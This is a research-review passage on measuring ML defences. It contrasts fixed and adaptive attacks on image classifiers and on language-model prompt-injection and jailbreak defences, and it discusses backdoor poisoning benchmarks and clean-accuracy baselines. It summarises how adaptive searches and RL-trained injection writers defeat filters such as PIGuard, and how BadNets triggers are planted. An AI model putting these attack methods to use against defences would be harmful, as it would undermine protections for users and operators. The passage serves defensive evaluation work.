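A stays at 5% here because the first attack was already tailored to the undefended model. If the search for a new attack finds one that hurts the undefended model more, A should fall too. Each model's score should be the lowest that any permitted attack has produced. An adaptive attack doesn't always produce the lowest score. *AutoDojo* rewrites prompt injections in response to the agent under test, and in a few cases it succeeded less often than the fixed attack, mostly against weak defences. One reason is that its search must return an injection that differs from those it started with.

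### DeepSec and replayed inputs

DeepSec, a platform published in 2019, compares attacks and defences on image classifiers. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform*, objected that it generated its adversarial images on an undefended model and reused them on the defended ones. DeepSec's developers had described their tests as white-box and non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker can see the model's internals but doesn't redesign the attack. Carlini replied that even such a test must run the attack on each defended model, though perhaps without modifying it. Reusing the images represents an attacker who has never seen or queried the defence.

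Replaying also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DeepSec tested the defended models only on images that had fooled the undefended one. Against one adversarially trained model, the LLC attack succeeded on 39% of its images, and ILLC, a stronger version that repeats LLC's step many times, succeeded on 16.3%. But DeepSec tested LLC on only 134 images and ILLC on 1,000, so LLC succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

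Carlini's other main objection was that DeepSec ranked defences by their average score over many attacks. If a defence stops nine attacks completely and a tenth always succeeds, its average is 90%, but an attacker will use the tenth.

DeepSec also had implementation errors, separate from the problem of replaying inputs. Carlini found a significant flaw in all five implementations he checked, four attacks and one defence. His own version of one standard attack succeeded 66% of the time on DeepSec's model, while DeepSec reported 30.4%. He accepted that transfer may be interesting in itself and asked readers to apply DeepSec's conclusions only to transfer. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) still used DeepSec as its test platform three years later.

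### Image defences under adaptive attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave the best-known early demonstration of the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They showed that a family of image defences appeared robust only because of distorted gradients, and developed attacks that worked despite the distortion.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences to see whether these better tests had produced reliable results. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below what had been claimed. For most, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model, so the defence gave almost no benefit.

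Almost all of the thirteen original evaluations included an adaptive attack, but many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without regard to what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Every team they contacted agreed that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't show that every published defence fails. But they selected them before they knew the results, and they report every defence they selected.

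The threat model also matters. One of the thirteen defences, The Odds are Odd, did well on CIFAR-10 when Mahmood and colleagues tested it against an attacker who couldn't see inside the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker full access and got past the defence. Both results can be correct, and the model's owner has to decide which attacker is realistic.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. Suppose a plain model scores 5% under attack, an adversarially trained model 45%, and a model with both adversarial training and a new defence 40%. The new defence seems to add 35 points if the baseline is the plain model, but it loses 5 points against the adversarially trained model, which is the fair baseline.

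### Language model defences under adaptive attack

Language model researchers repeated much of this history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human attackers, choosing the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve.

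On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% under the adaptive search. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence and 95% when the attacker did.

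More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because only one of hundreds had to succeed on each test, but a real service also faces many attackers at once.

These figures show that the original evaluations were misleading, but they don't measure how much each defence helps. For that, readers also need the undefended model's score under an equally strong attack. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so they warn against comparing the defences with one another. The 47.0% for undefended GPT-4.1 in the *Kairos* tests and the 96% for Meta-SecAlign come from different attacks and different underlying models, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that security training doubled the danger.

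*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing undefended row. It trains a small language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it whenever one succeeds. The attacker can query the target and read its answers but can't see inside it. The target is Qwen3-4B, tested alone or with one of seven defences on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about a document. The fixed attack in the table combines several well-known tricks, and the adaptive figures give the success rate for a single attempt. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

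| Defence | Clean utility | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Reduction, fixed attack | Reduction, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | – | – |
| Prompt sandwiching | 74% | 76% | 91% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Warning in the prompt | 73% | 83% | 92% | 2 points | 0 |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 27 points | 0 |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 60 points | 3 points |
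| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 63 points | 10 points |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 63 points | 43 points |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 73 points | 40 points |

PIGuard and DataFilter, which both screen outside text, protect equally well against the fixed attack. A developer would naturally choose PIGuard because it barely lowers clean utility. Under the adaptive attack, however, PIGuard retains less than a sixth of the protection measured under the fixed attack, while DataFilter retains about two thirds.

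DataSentinel's 52% averages very different results. On the four question-answering sets, the defended model's clean utility is at least 98%, but the attack succeeds 77% to 91% of the time. On a task of finding a passage in a long text, the attack succeeds only 2% of the time, but clean utility is 8%, compared with 100% for the undefended model. Much of the average protection therefore comes from tasks on which the defended model is nearly useless.

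Yin and colleagues report attack success but no task score under attack, so their results don't give A, Da or recovery. One of their attacker's goals is to make the model reply with a false error message, which would also keep it from completing the user's task.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams, since Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies and the DeepSec critique. However, others can easily check a successful attack, and separate groups have found the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate for each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by only 11.5 points.

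An adaptive result also depends heavily on what the attacker may do. Three of these studies attacked PIGuard:

| Study | Attacker's feedback | Attack success against PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo*, with GPT-4o-mini | only whether each injection succeeded, over six rounds | 28.0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | also the detector's confidence score | 71% |
| Yin and colleagues, with Qwen3-4B | the target's answers, over 15,000 training queries | 82% |

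The models and tasks also differ, so the extra feedback may not explain the whole difference. In *AutoDojo*, the same procedure succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so PIGuard still prevented nearly half of this limited attacker's successes. PIGuard had looked perfect against the fixed attack, which had a success rate of 0.0%.

### Is the attack strong enough for the defended model?

Attacking the undefended model is a positive control, but it only shows that the attack works on that model. The defence may disable the attack program without removing the weakness, so the evaluator also needs evidence from the defended model.

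One way to check an attack is to give the attacker a larger budget. Every image permitted under a small budget is also permitted under a larger one, so the true worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Carlini found that DeepSec's results broke this rule. An attacker who could change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.6, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Accuracy well above guessing at that budget means the attack has failed to find images that fool the classifier, even though they exist.

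Giving the attack more computing time should never help the defence, provided the evaluator keeps the best attack found so far. A score that stops falling as effort grows is encouraging, but the attack may be stuck. Yin and colleagues compared PISmith with ordinary reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Both methods used 32,000 queries, but PISmith succeeded 87% of the time and ordinary reinforcement learning 5%. Early successes were so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning settled on a few similar injections and stopped exploring. An evaluator who had tried only that method could have reported in good faith that an adaptive attack had failed.

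For image classifiers, another check is to compare attacks that use the model's gradient with attacks that don't. An attacker who can see the gradient has more information, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well. If they do worse, the defence is probably distorting the gradient, and the evaluator should report the lower of the two accuracies and repair the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found several cases where a gradient-free attack was the better choice. The check is less useful for language models. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the words directly.

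Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test. They plant a weakness in the defended model and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies that lie well inside the attacker's budget, and one or more that lie exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to tell the copies inside the budget from those at its limit.
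3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. Every copy at the limit is now a permitted alteration that changes the model's answer.
4. Run the original attack from the unaltered image and record whether it finds any such alteration.

In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, an attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of images. They also try random alterations, because a test that random guessing can pass is a poor measure of the attack. For a defence with a detector, they run the test again with the goal reversed, so the attack must find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one version.

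They applied the test to thirteen published defences, at least five of which were also among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen. Eleven of the original evaluations failed the test. In one, the attack found the planted weakness for only 4% of images. The researchers traced this to a programming error that let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack, corrected it, and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20. The attack then found every planted weakness, and the defence's own accuracy under attack dropped from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. In another evaluation, the attack had ignored the defence's detector, and a better attack reduced the defence's score from 99% to below 12%.

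Two faulty evaluations passed the test. One attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy, with random alterations succeeding more than 75% of the time. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke defences also failed the test. A failure therefore means a better attack probably exists, but it doesn't show that the reported score is far off.

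The test suits classifiers that end in a simple final layer. Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of other defences to build their own versions. For an agent, that might mean putting a known gap in a filter and checking that the attack finds it.

A stronger attack can't expose every evaluation mistake. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an error in what a language model's guardrail is allowed to read during evaluation. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the defence's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending on the text in one internal slot.

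### The cost and limits of adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues say they cannot be automated. This can make comparisons between defences unfair. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the second may look safer only because they spent less time on it.

Automated attackers partly solve this. *AutoDojo* searches for six rounds per injection, and its comparison with four earlier adaptive attacks allows all of them the same number of trials on the agent. PISmith used 32,000 queries in total against Meta-SecAlign, while one of the search methods it was compared with used 194,140 and succeeded far less often. These tools make the effort repeatable, but even with equal effort, an attack may suit some defences better than others. A sensible compromise is to run a standard adaptive attack on everything, then let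 people try to do better and report how long they spent.

Evaluators should also say when they couldn't adapt the attack to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests combinations of jailbreak defences. Every figure it reports was measured against an attacker who knows the defence, and it identifies the one defence that the researchers couldn't attack adaptively within their budget.

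A deeper objection is that even a very good attack proves only an upper bound on robustness. In PISmith's AgentDojo tests of GPT-5-nano, a model with built-in protection against injections, an attacker trained only on office tasks succeeded 24% of the time in a single attempt. After training on a wider range of tasks, it succeeded 52% of the time. The model had not changed, so the first figure overstated its resistance.

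The measured Da is still a useful upper bound on the true defence benefit, because true A can't be below zero. If an adaptive attack lowers the invented classifier's accuracy to 8%, the defence can't add more than 8 points of accuracy under that threat model, however badly the evaluator measured A. A high measured Da doesn't show that the benefit is large, because a later attack may lower it.

Some developers may also object that the attackers in these studies are unrealistically powerful. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. That standard is reasonable for a bank, but the owner of a minor website may be content with a defence that takes a lot of computing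 to break. The owner can include a query limit in the threat model, as long as the service enforces it and the evaluator applies it to both models.

Static tests are still useful for narrower purposes. They are easy enough to run after every software update, and failing one is enough to show that a defence is weak. They also estimate protection against people who copy old attacks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block some of these unsophisticated attacks. A report can include both static and adaptive scores if it labels them clearly and bases any claim about determined attackers on the adaptive score.

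### What a certified guarantee changes

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no permitted alteration can change the model's answer on a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which such a proof exists. It gives a lower bound, while an attack gives an upper one:

certified accuracy ≤ true Da ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack tried

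Suppose a different defence has a certified accuracy of 30% and scores 41% under the best available attack, while A, the undefended model's accuracy under attack, is measured at 5%. The defended model's true score under attack is between 30% and 41%. The true A is at most 5%, so the defence benefit is at least 25 points, whatever attack someone invents later. If an attack lowered the defended score below 30%, there would have to be an error in the proof, the software or the attack.

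Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, is one way to obtain such a proof. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, no alteration shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The length is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. More noise can extend the protected distance but makes ordinary images harder to recognise, so certification often has a clean cost too. As of 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues judged that certified defences had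 not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training.

The guarantee covers only the alterations considered in the proof. A proof that limits alterations by straight-line distance does not cover an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.

Some agent defences, such as CaMeL and ROPE, offer a related kind of protection by tracking where information came from and restricting what untrusted text can influence. According to *AutoDojo*, an attacker can't defeat them just by rewording an injection if their policies are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in *AutoDojo*'s tests, but on four of the five models it also reduced performance the most when there was no attack. Xinhang Ma is the first author of both *AutoDojo* and ROPE, so ROPE's good results in those tests need independent confirmation.

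*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that out-of-band defences still lack a standard, independent adaptive evaluation. CaMeL's own developers have demonstrated side channels, indirect ways for information to leak past its controls. An adaptive attack on such a system should target the assumptions behind its guarantee, for example by exploiting a policy that permits a payment it should block.

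## What counts as clean when the attack happens during training?

An adversarial perturbation or a prompt injection is entirely in the input, so an evaluator can measure clean performance by leaving it out. With a backdoor, leaving out the trigger makes the input ordinary, but the model is still poisoned. "Clean accuracy" can therefore mean either a poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs or the accuracy of a model that was never poisoned.

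Either could serve as the clean baseline, C, depending on whether "no attack" means no trigger or no poisoning.

### Two candidates for the clean baseline

BackdoorBench is a public benchmark that pairs backdoor attacks with defences. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues give both clean scores for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. For the BadNets attack, they put a small white square in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelled them all as one class, the target class. The poisoned model learned to assign the target class to any image with the square.

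The researchers then tried several defences. Fine-tuning continues training the model on a small set of images known to be clean. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for training images that the model learns suspiciously fast, and trains the model to get those wrong.

| Vision transformer, BadNets attack | Ordinary images correct | Attack success | Triggered images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 96.56% | – | – |
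| Poisoned, no defence | 94.58% | 94.11% | 5.66% |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned | 42.00% | 8.81% | 38.60% |
| Poisoned, with ABL | 10.00% | 0.00% | 11.11% |

The last column, which BackdoorBench calls robust accuracy, gives A for the undefended model and Da for a defended one. Fine-tuning lowered attack success by 85.3 points but raised accuracy on triggered images by only 32.9 points. Most of the triggered images that the model stopped assigning to the target class went to another wrong class. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 52.6 points.

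The figures for ABL match those of a model that gives every image the same label, one other than the attacker's target. Such a model gets one class in ten right and has an attack success rate of 0%. It also gets one in nine triggered images right, because the test leaves out images that already belong to the target class. If the test counted those images, even a perfect model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% on a dataset with ten equal classes.

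For BadNets, the two clean baselines are only 2.0 points apart. The gap is much larger for SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class without changing their labels. The transformer poisoned with SIG got 87.01% of ordinary images and 7.28% of triggered images right. Attack damage is therefore 79.7 points measured from the poisoned model's clean accuracy and 89.3 points measured from the never-poisoned model's. The difference is accuracy that the owner loses even if the attacker never uses the trigger. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with SIG puts the pattern on every training image of one class, so the model probably never learned to recognise that class without it.

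Papers on attacks and papers on defences also use "clean accuracy drop" to mean different things. In a paper on an attack, it normally means the accuracy lost through poisoning, which the attacker wants to keep small so that the owner notices nothing. In a paper on a defence, it means the accuracy that the poisoned model loses when the owner applies the defence. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the first sense and reports a drop of less than one point for a backdoor that the attacker plants by changing only labels. FLIP, an earlier attack of this kind, had an average drop of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 but a drop of up to 13.3 points for the class whose images the attacker had relabelled, which an owner who checked only the average could easily miss.

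### What the usual report combines

Researchers usually report clean accuracy and attack success before and after applying a backdoor defence. All four numbers come from the poisoned model. BackdoorBench follows this pattern and adds robust accuracy. Its 2022 version had eight attacks and nine defences, and its developers, Wu and colleagues, ran 8,000 pairings of attack and defence with different datasets, networks and poisoning rates. Defences that repair a finished model generally received clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The developers kept each method's settings the same across tests instead of tuning them, because a real defender would have no rule for choosing better ones. Their main results come from a single training run for each pairing, using one random seed.

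The fall in the poisoned model's clean accuracy includes the harm the defence would do to any model and any extra harm it does because this model has a backdoor. The fall also depends on how accurate the poisoned model was before the defence.

Fine-tuning with the same settings left five of six poisoned transformers with an accuracy of 33% to 45%, while the sixth kept 89.56%. Backdoors may be hard to remove from transformers without lowering accuracy, or the settings, which the researchers carried over from other types of network, may ruin any transformer. The five low scores suggest that the settings were at fault, but the sixth score counts against this. Fine-tuning the never-poisoned transformer in the same way would have helped to decide between the explanations, but the results do not include that test.

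### The defence effectiveness rating

BackdoorBench also combines the two changes into one number, the defence effectiveness rating (DER). Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, give the formula as

DER = ½ [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1]

Here ΔA is the fall in attack success and ΔQ is the fall in clean accuracy, both expressed as fractions. (A here stands for the attack success rate, not the attacked baseline.) A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% without changing clean accuracy scores 1.

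For the fine-tuned transformer, DER is ½ (0.853 − 0.526 + 1), or about 0.66. For the transformer that ABL reduced to guessing, DER is about 0.55, which is slightly better than the 0.5 for using no defence.

The second max in the formula replaces any gain in accuracy with zero. Suppose that in each of three tests of a defence, attack success falls from 95% to 5% and accuracy after the defence is 93%.

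| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ΔQ | DER | Rating without the second max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 93% | 0.01 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 93% | 93% | 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 90% | 93% | −0.03 | 0.950 | 0.965 |

There is a reasonable case for the max, because without it the defence would get its best rating on the model that was least accurate to begin with. But the max also hides the 3-point gain, which is a warning that something may be wrong with the poisoned model. Removing a backdoor shouldn't normally make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images.

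Xu and colleagues calculated the rating for five defences on BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The max turned an apparent gain into zero in 13 of 15 results for three of the attacks, and in none of the 25 results for five other attacks. The first three attacks shared a mistake in their training settings.

### What 183 papers report

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test backdoor defences, using 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. Papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%. Part of this gap is legitimate, because papers on defences that only detect poisoned data or models may report detection rates instead. Many papers also left out the attack success rate without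 the defence, so they lacked a positive control. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

The tests were often easy. More than 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and about 58% were tested against an adaptive attacker. Only about 5% of the papers reported the running time.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with about 15 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences with no poisoning. These are some of their averages for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

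| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 80.1% | 98.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 60.5% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 62.1% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.2% | 26.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 9.1% | 68.3% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 23.1% |

With I-BAU, Metasift and AIBD, accuracy was very low even without poisoning, and heavy poisoning lowered it only slightly. The difficulty of removing the backdoor therefore can't be the main cause of the low accuracy, though a reader who saw results only for the poisoned models might have thought it was.

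These averages mix different attacks and networks, and some runs failed, so small differences mean little. The researchers also used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made several defences look worse than they are. Metasift, for instance, did very badly on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and attack success at 1% or less.

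One of the review's recommendations is to report the accuracy of a model with the defence applied and no backdoor present. The researchers also ask for:

- running time, compared with the time taken without the defence
- repeated runs, with a measure of how much the results vary
- simple attacks as well as difficult and adaptive ones
- datasets and networks of different kinds, instead of many similar ones.

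The review's own repeated experiments support its request for several runs. Each defence tested was run ten times under one set of conditions. Clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but attack success varied widely for more than half. The experiments used only images and covered fewer than a tenth of the defences in the review.

### The never-poisoned twin

Abad and colleagues measured how accurate a model was after the defence when nobody had attacked, but did not turn this into a cost. Xu and colleagues do so in a preprint from October 2026. They name the method after the tare, the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts to find the weight of the goods. It has four steps:

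1. Train a poisoned model.
2. Train a twin with the same recipe, settings and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones.
3. Apply the same defence to both, with the same supply of clean images.
4. Measure the accuracy of both on ordinary images, before and after the defence.

The accuracy that the twin loses is the tare. It is the clean cost in the strict sense, because it shows what the defence takes away when nobody attacks at any stage. The cost that papers usually report is the poisoned model's loss. Xu and colleagues split it into three parts:

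reported cost = interaction + tare + baseline drift

The interaction is the poisoned model's loss minus the twin's loss. Baseline drift is an adjustment for papers that measure the loss from another model's accuracy instead of the poisoned model's own. This adjustment is zero in all the main results.

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) is a defence that generates images altered to fool the model, then trains the model to resist them. The researchers tested SAU against BadNets on CIFAR-10, using eleven pairs, each made up of a poisoned model and its twin. The accuracies below are approximate averages calculated from the published differences.

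| | Before SAU | After SAU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 91.01% | 2.70 points |
| Poisoned model | 91.65% | 90.26% | 1.39 points |

The reported loss for SAU is 1.39 points, the tare is 2.70 and the interaction is 1.39 − 2.70 = −1.31. An owner who read only the usual report and applied SAU as a precaution to a model without a backdoor would expect to lose about 1.4 points but would lose nearly twice that.

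The interaction is negative because SAU lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by less than the clean model's. Poisoning had already lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and SAU brought both models down to nearly the same level. The negative interaction therefore does not mean that removing the backdoor improved the model.

The tare varied greatly among the eight defences that the researchers tested on BadNets.

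| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, appears not to reduce the poisoned model's accuracy on clean images, but it lowered the twin's by about a point. Fine-tuning alone has a larger reported loss, but it lowered the twin's accuracy by almost nothing. Which model's result matters more to an owner depends partly on how likely the owner's model is to contain a backdoor.

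ABL's result is a failure of the defence rather than an ordinary loss of accuracy. According to Wu and colleagues, BackdoorBench's version always treats 1% of the training images as poisoned, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. In a twin, nearly all of those must be ordinary images, and training the model to get them wrong probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

Neural Cleanse first searches the model for signs of a trigger and repairs it only if it finds some. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the 11 twins, and repairing those five lowered their scores by 2.71 points on average.

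The loss in accuracy also depends on how many clean images the defender has. In a separate set of tests on models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Readers therefore can't compare reported accuracy losses between papers that don't state how much clean data the defender had.

### Poisoned models that started too low

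Some of BackdoorBench's poisoned models were less accurate than they should have been, which made several defences look beneficial. The cause was the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Developers usually lower it during training so that the model makes large changes early and fine adjustments at the end. BackdoorBench normally lowers it smoothly over 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

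For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench instead lowers the learning rate in steps, starting at epoch 100. Training on CIFAR-10 ends at epoch 100, so the rate never falls. The original code for these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the old steps. Its 2022 supplement discloses the settings for WaNet and Input-Aware.

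Xu and colleagues tested the effect by swapping the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changing nothing else. WaNet is an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. The tare in this table is the average for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, a variant of fine-tuning. Each row comes from eleven training runs.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Average tare |
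|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | falls smoothly | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets | falls smoothly (original setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

A negative tare means that the defence made a model with no backdoor more accurate. This happened only when the learning rate never fell, and then it happened with both attacks. Of the 132 individual results, 131 followed this pattern. The apparent benefit therefore came from the learning-rate schedule, not from removing a backdoor. On the poisoned WaNet models, correcting the schedule reduced the defences' apparent accuracy gain from 3.07 points to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

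The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning and NAD tend to bring a model to a certain level of accuracy, whatever its starting point. On the public leaderboard, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models ranged over 31 points before these defences and over only 3.5 points after them. If the level after the defence is roughly constant, then

reported cost ≈ starting accuracy − constant

and a model that starts below the constant appears to gain. Fine-tuning does more than supply the missing phase of training, however. About three quarters of the rise on the WaNet twin came before any fall in the learning rate.

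The reversal also appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and with another network architecture. The researchers deliberately produced the fault in BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit with sound WaNet settings, by cutting training from 200 epochs to 100. The twin then started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning seemed to improve it by 6.10 points.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that proposed backdoor defences and cited BackdoorBench to find out how far the error had spread. In two of them, a claim that the defence did not lower accuracy depended on the affected attacks. The paper that introduced TSBD reported average accuracy of 91.70% with the defence and 91.34% without it. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the original schedule and fell by 2.59 points with the corrected one. The paper that introduced CGD claimed a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. On the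 twins, CGD raised accuracy by 2.43 points with the original schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points with the corrected one.

The damage to the literature seems modest. Xu and colleagues put it at about one sentence for each of the two methods. They also accept that the reported gains were real in one sense, because someone who received such an under-trained model would benefit from fine-tuning it. But that benefit would come from further training, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

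### What the twin can't settle

The twin shows how much a defence lowers performance when there is no backdoor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing one. For SAU, the interaction is −1.31 points, while the poisoned model is 0.76 points below its twin after the defence. The two figures have opposite signs because only the interaction subtracts the 2.06-point gap that existed before the defence.

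A fair comparison would need a never-poisoned model that started at the same accuracy as the poisoned one. The researchers tried to make such models in another set of tests, but the result depended on how they lowered the starting accuracy. The estimated cost of removal was −1.14 points when they used noise and +0.41 points when they used a shortage of training data. They conclude that their results do not determine how much of the cost is due to removal, so they list the tare beside the reported cost and leave that cost uncorrected.

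The poisoned model's starting accuracy also has no effect on most rankings of defences. All defences against one attack start from the same poisoned model, so a low starting accuracy shifts every reported accuracy loss by the same amount. When Xu and colleagues recalculated DER with a better-trained reference model, their eight defences stayed in the same order. The starting accuracy does matter when comparing losses between attacks, averaging over several attacks, or interpreting a negative loss as an improvement.

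The twins in the main tests were not perfectly clean either, because BackdoorBench does not run an attack without poisoned images. Their training sets contained up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000, and any twin with an attack success rate above 5% was rejected. Using twins with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points, which is small compared with SAU's tare of 2.70 but not with fine-tuning's 0.13. With these fully clean twins, fine-tuning's tare was 0.07 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

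ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. The benchmark chose how many to remove by looking at attack success on the test set, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have. Under a rule that a defender could use, ANP's tare on BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

Xu and colleagues wrote down many of their predictions before running the tests, and several failed. They expected the schedule to reverse the tare at a poisoning rate of 1% as well, but the models didn't learn most of the backdoors, so they counted all four predictions for that rate as failures. They also expected the reported accuracy loss to rise when they increased BadNets poisoning from 5% to 20%. It fell for all eight defences because heavier poisoning had lowered the starting accuracy, so there was less accuracy to lose. When they lowered the starting accuracy in other ways, such as by shortening the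 training run, fine-tuning still raised it, but not always to the same final level.

The preprint is very recent. The researchers kept their own record of their predictions instead of using an outside registry, only one person classified the 48 papers, and the code and data are available only on request. Others can still check the central finding without relying on any of these, because the schedule is in BackdoorBench's public settings and the correction takes a few lines. The size of the tare is less certain outside the conditions tested, because all the main results come from small images and fairly small networks. The researchers base no claim on their exploratory tests with language models.

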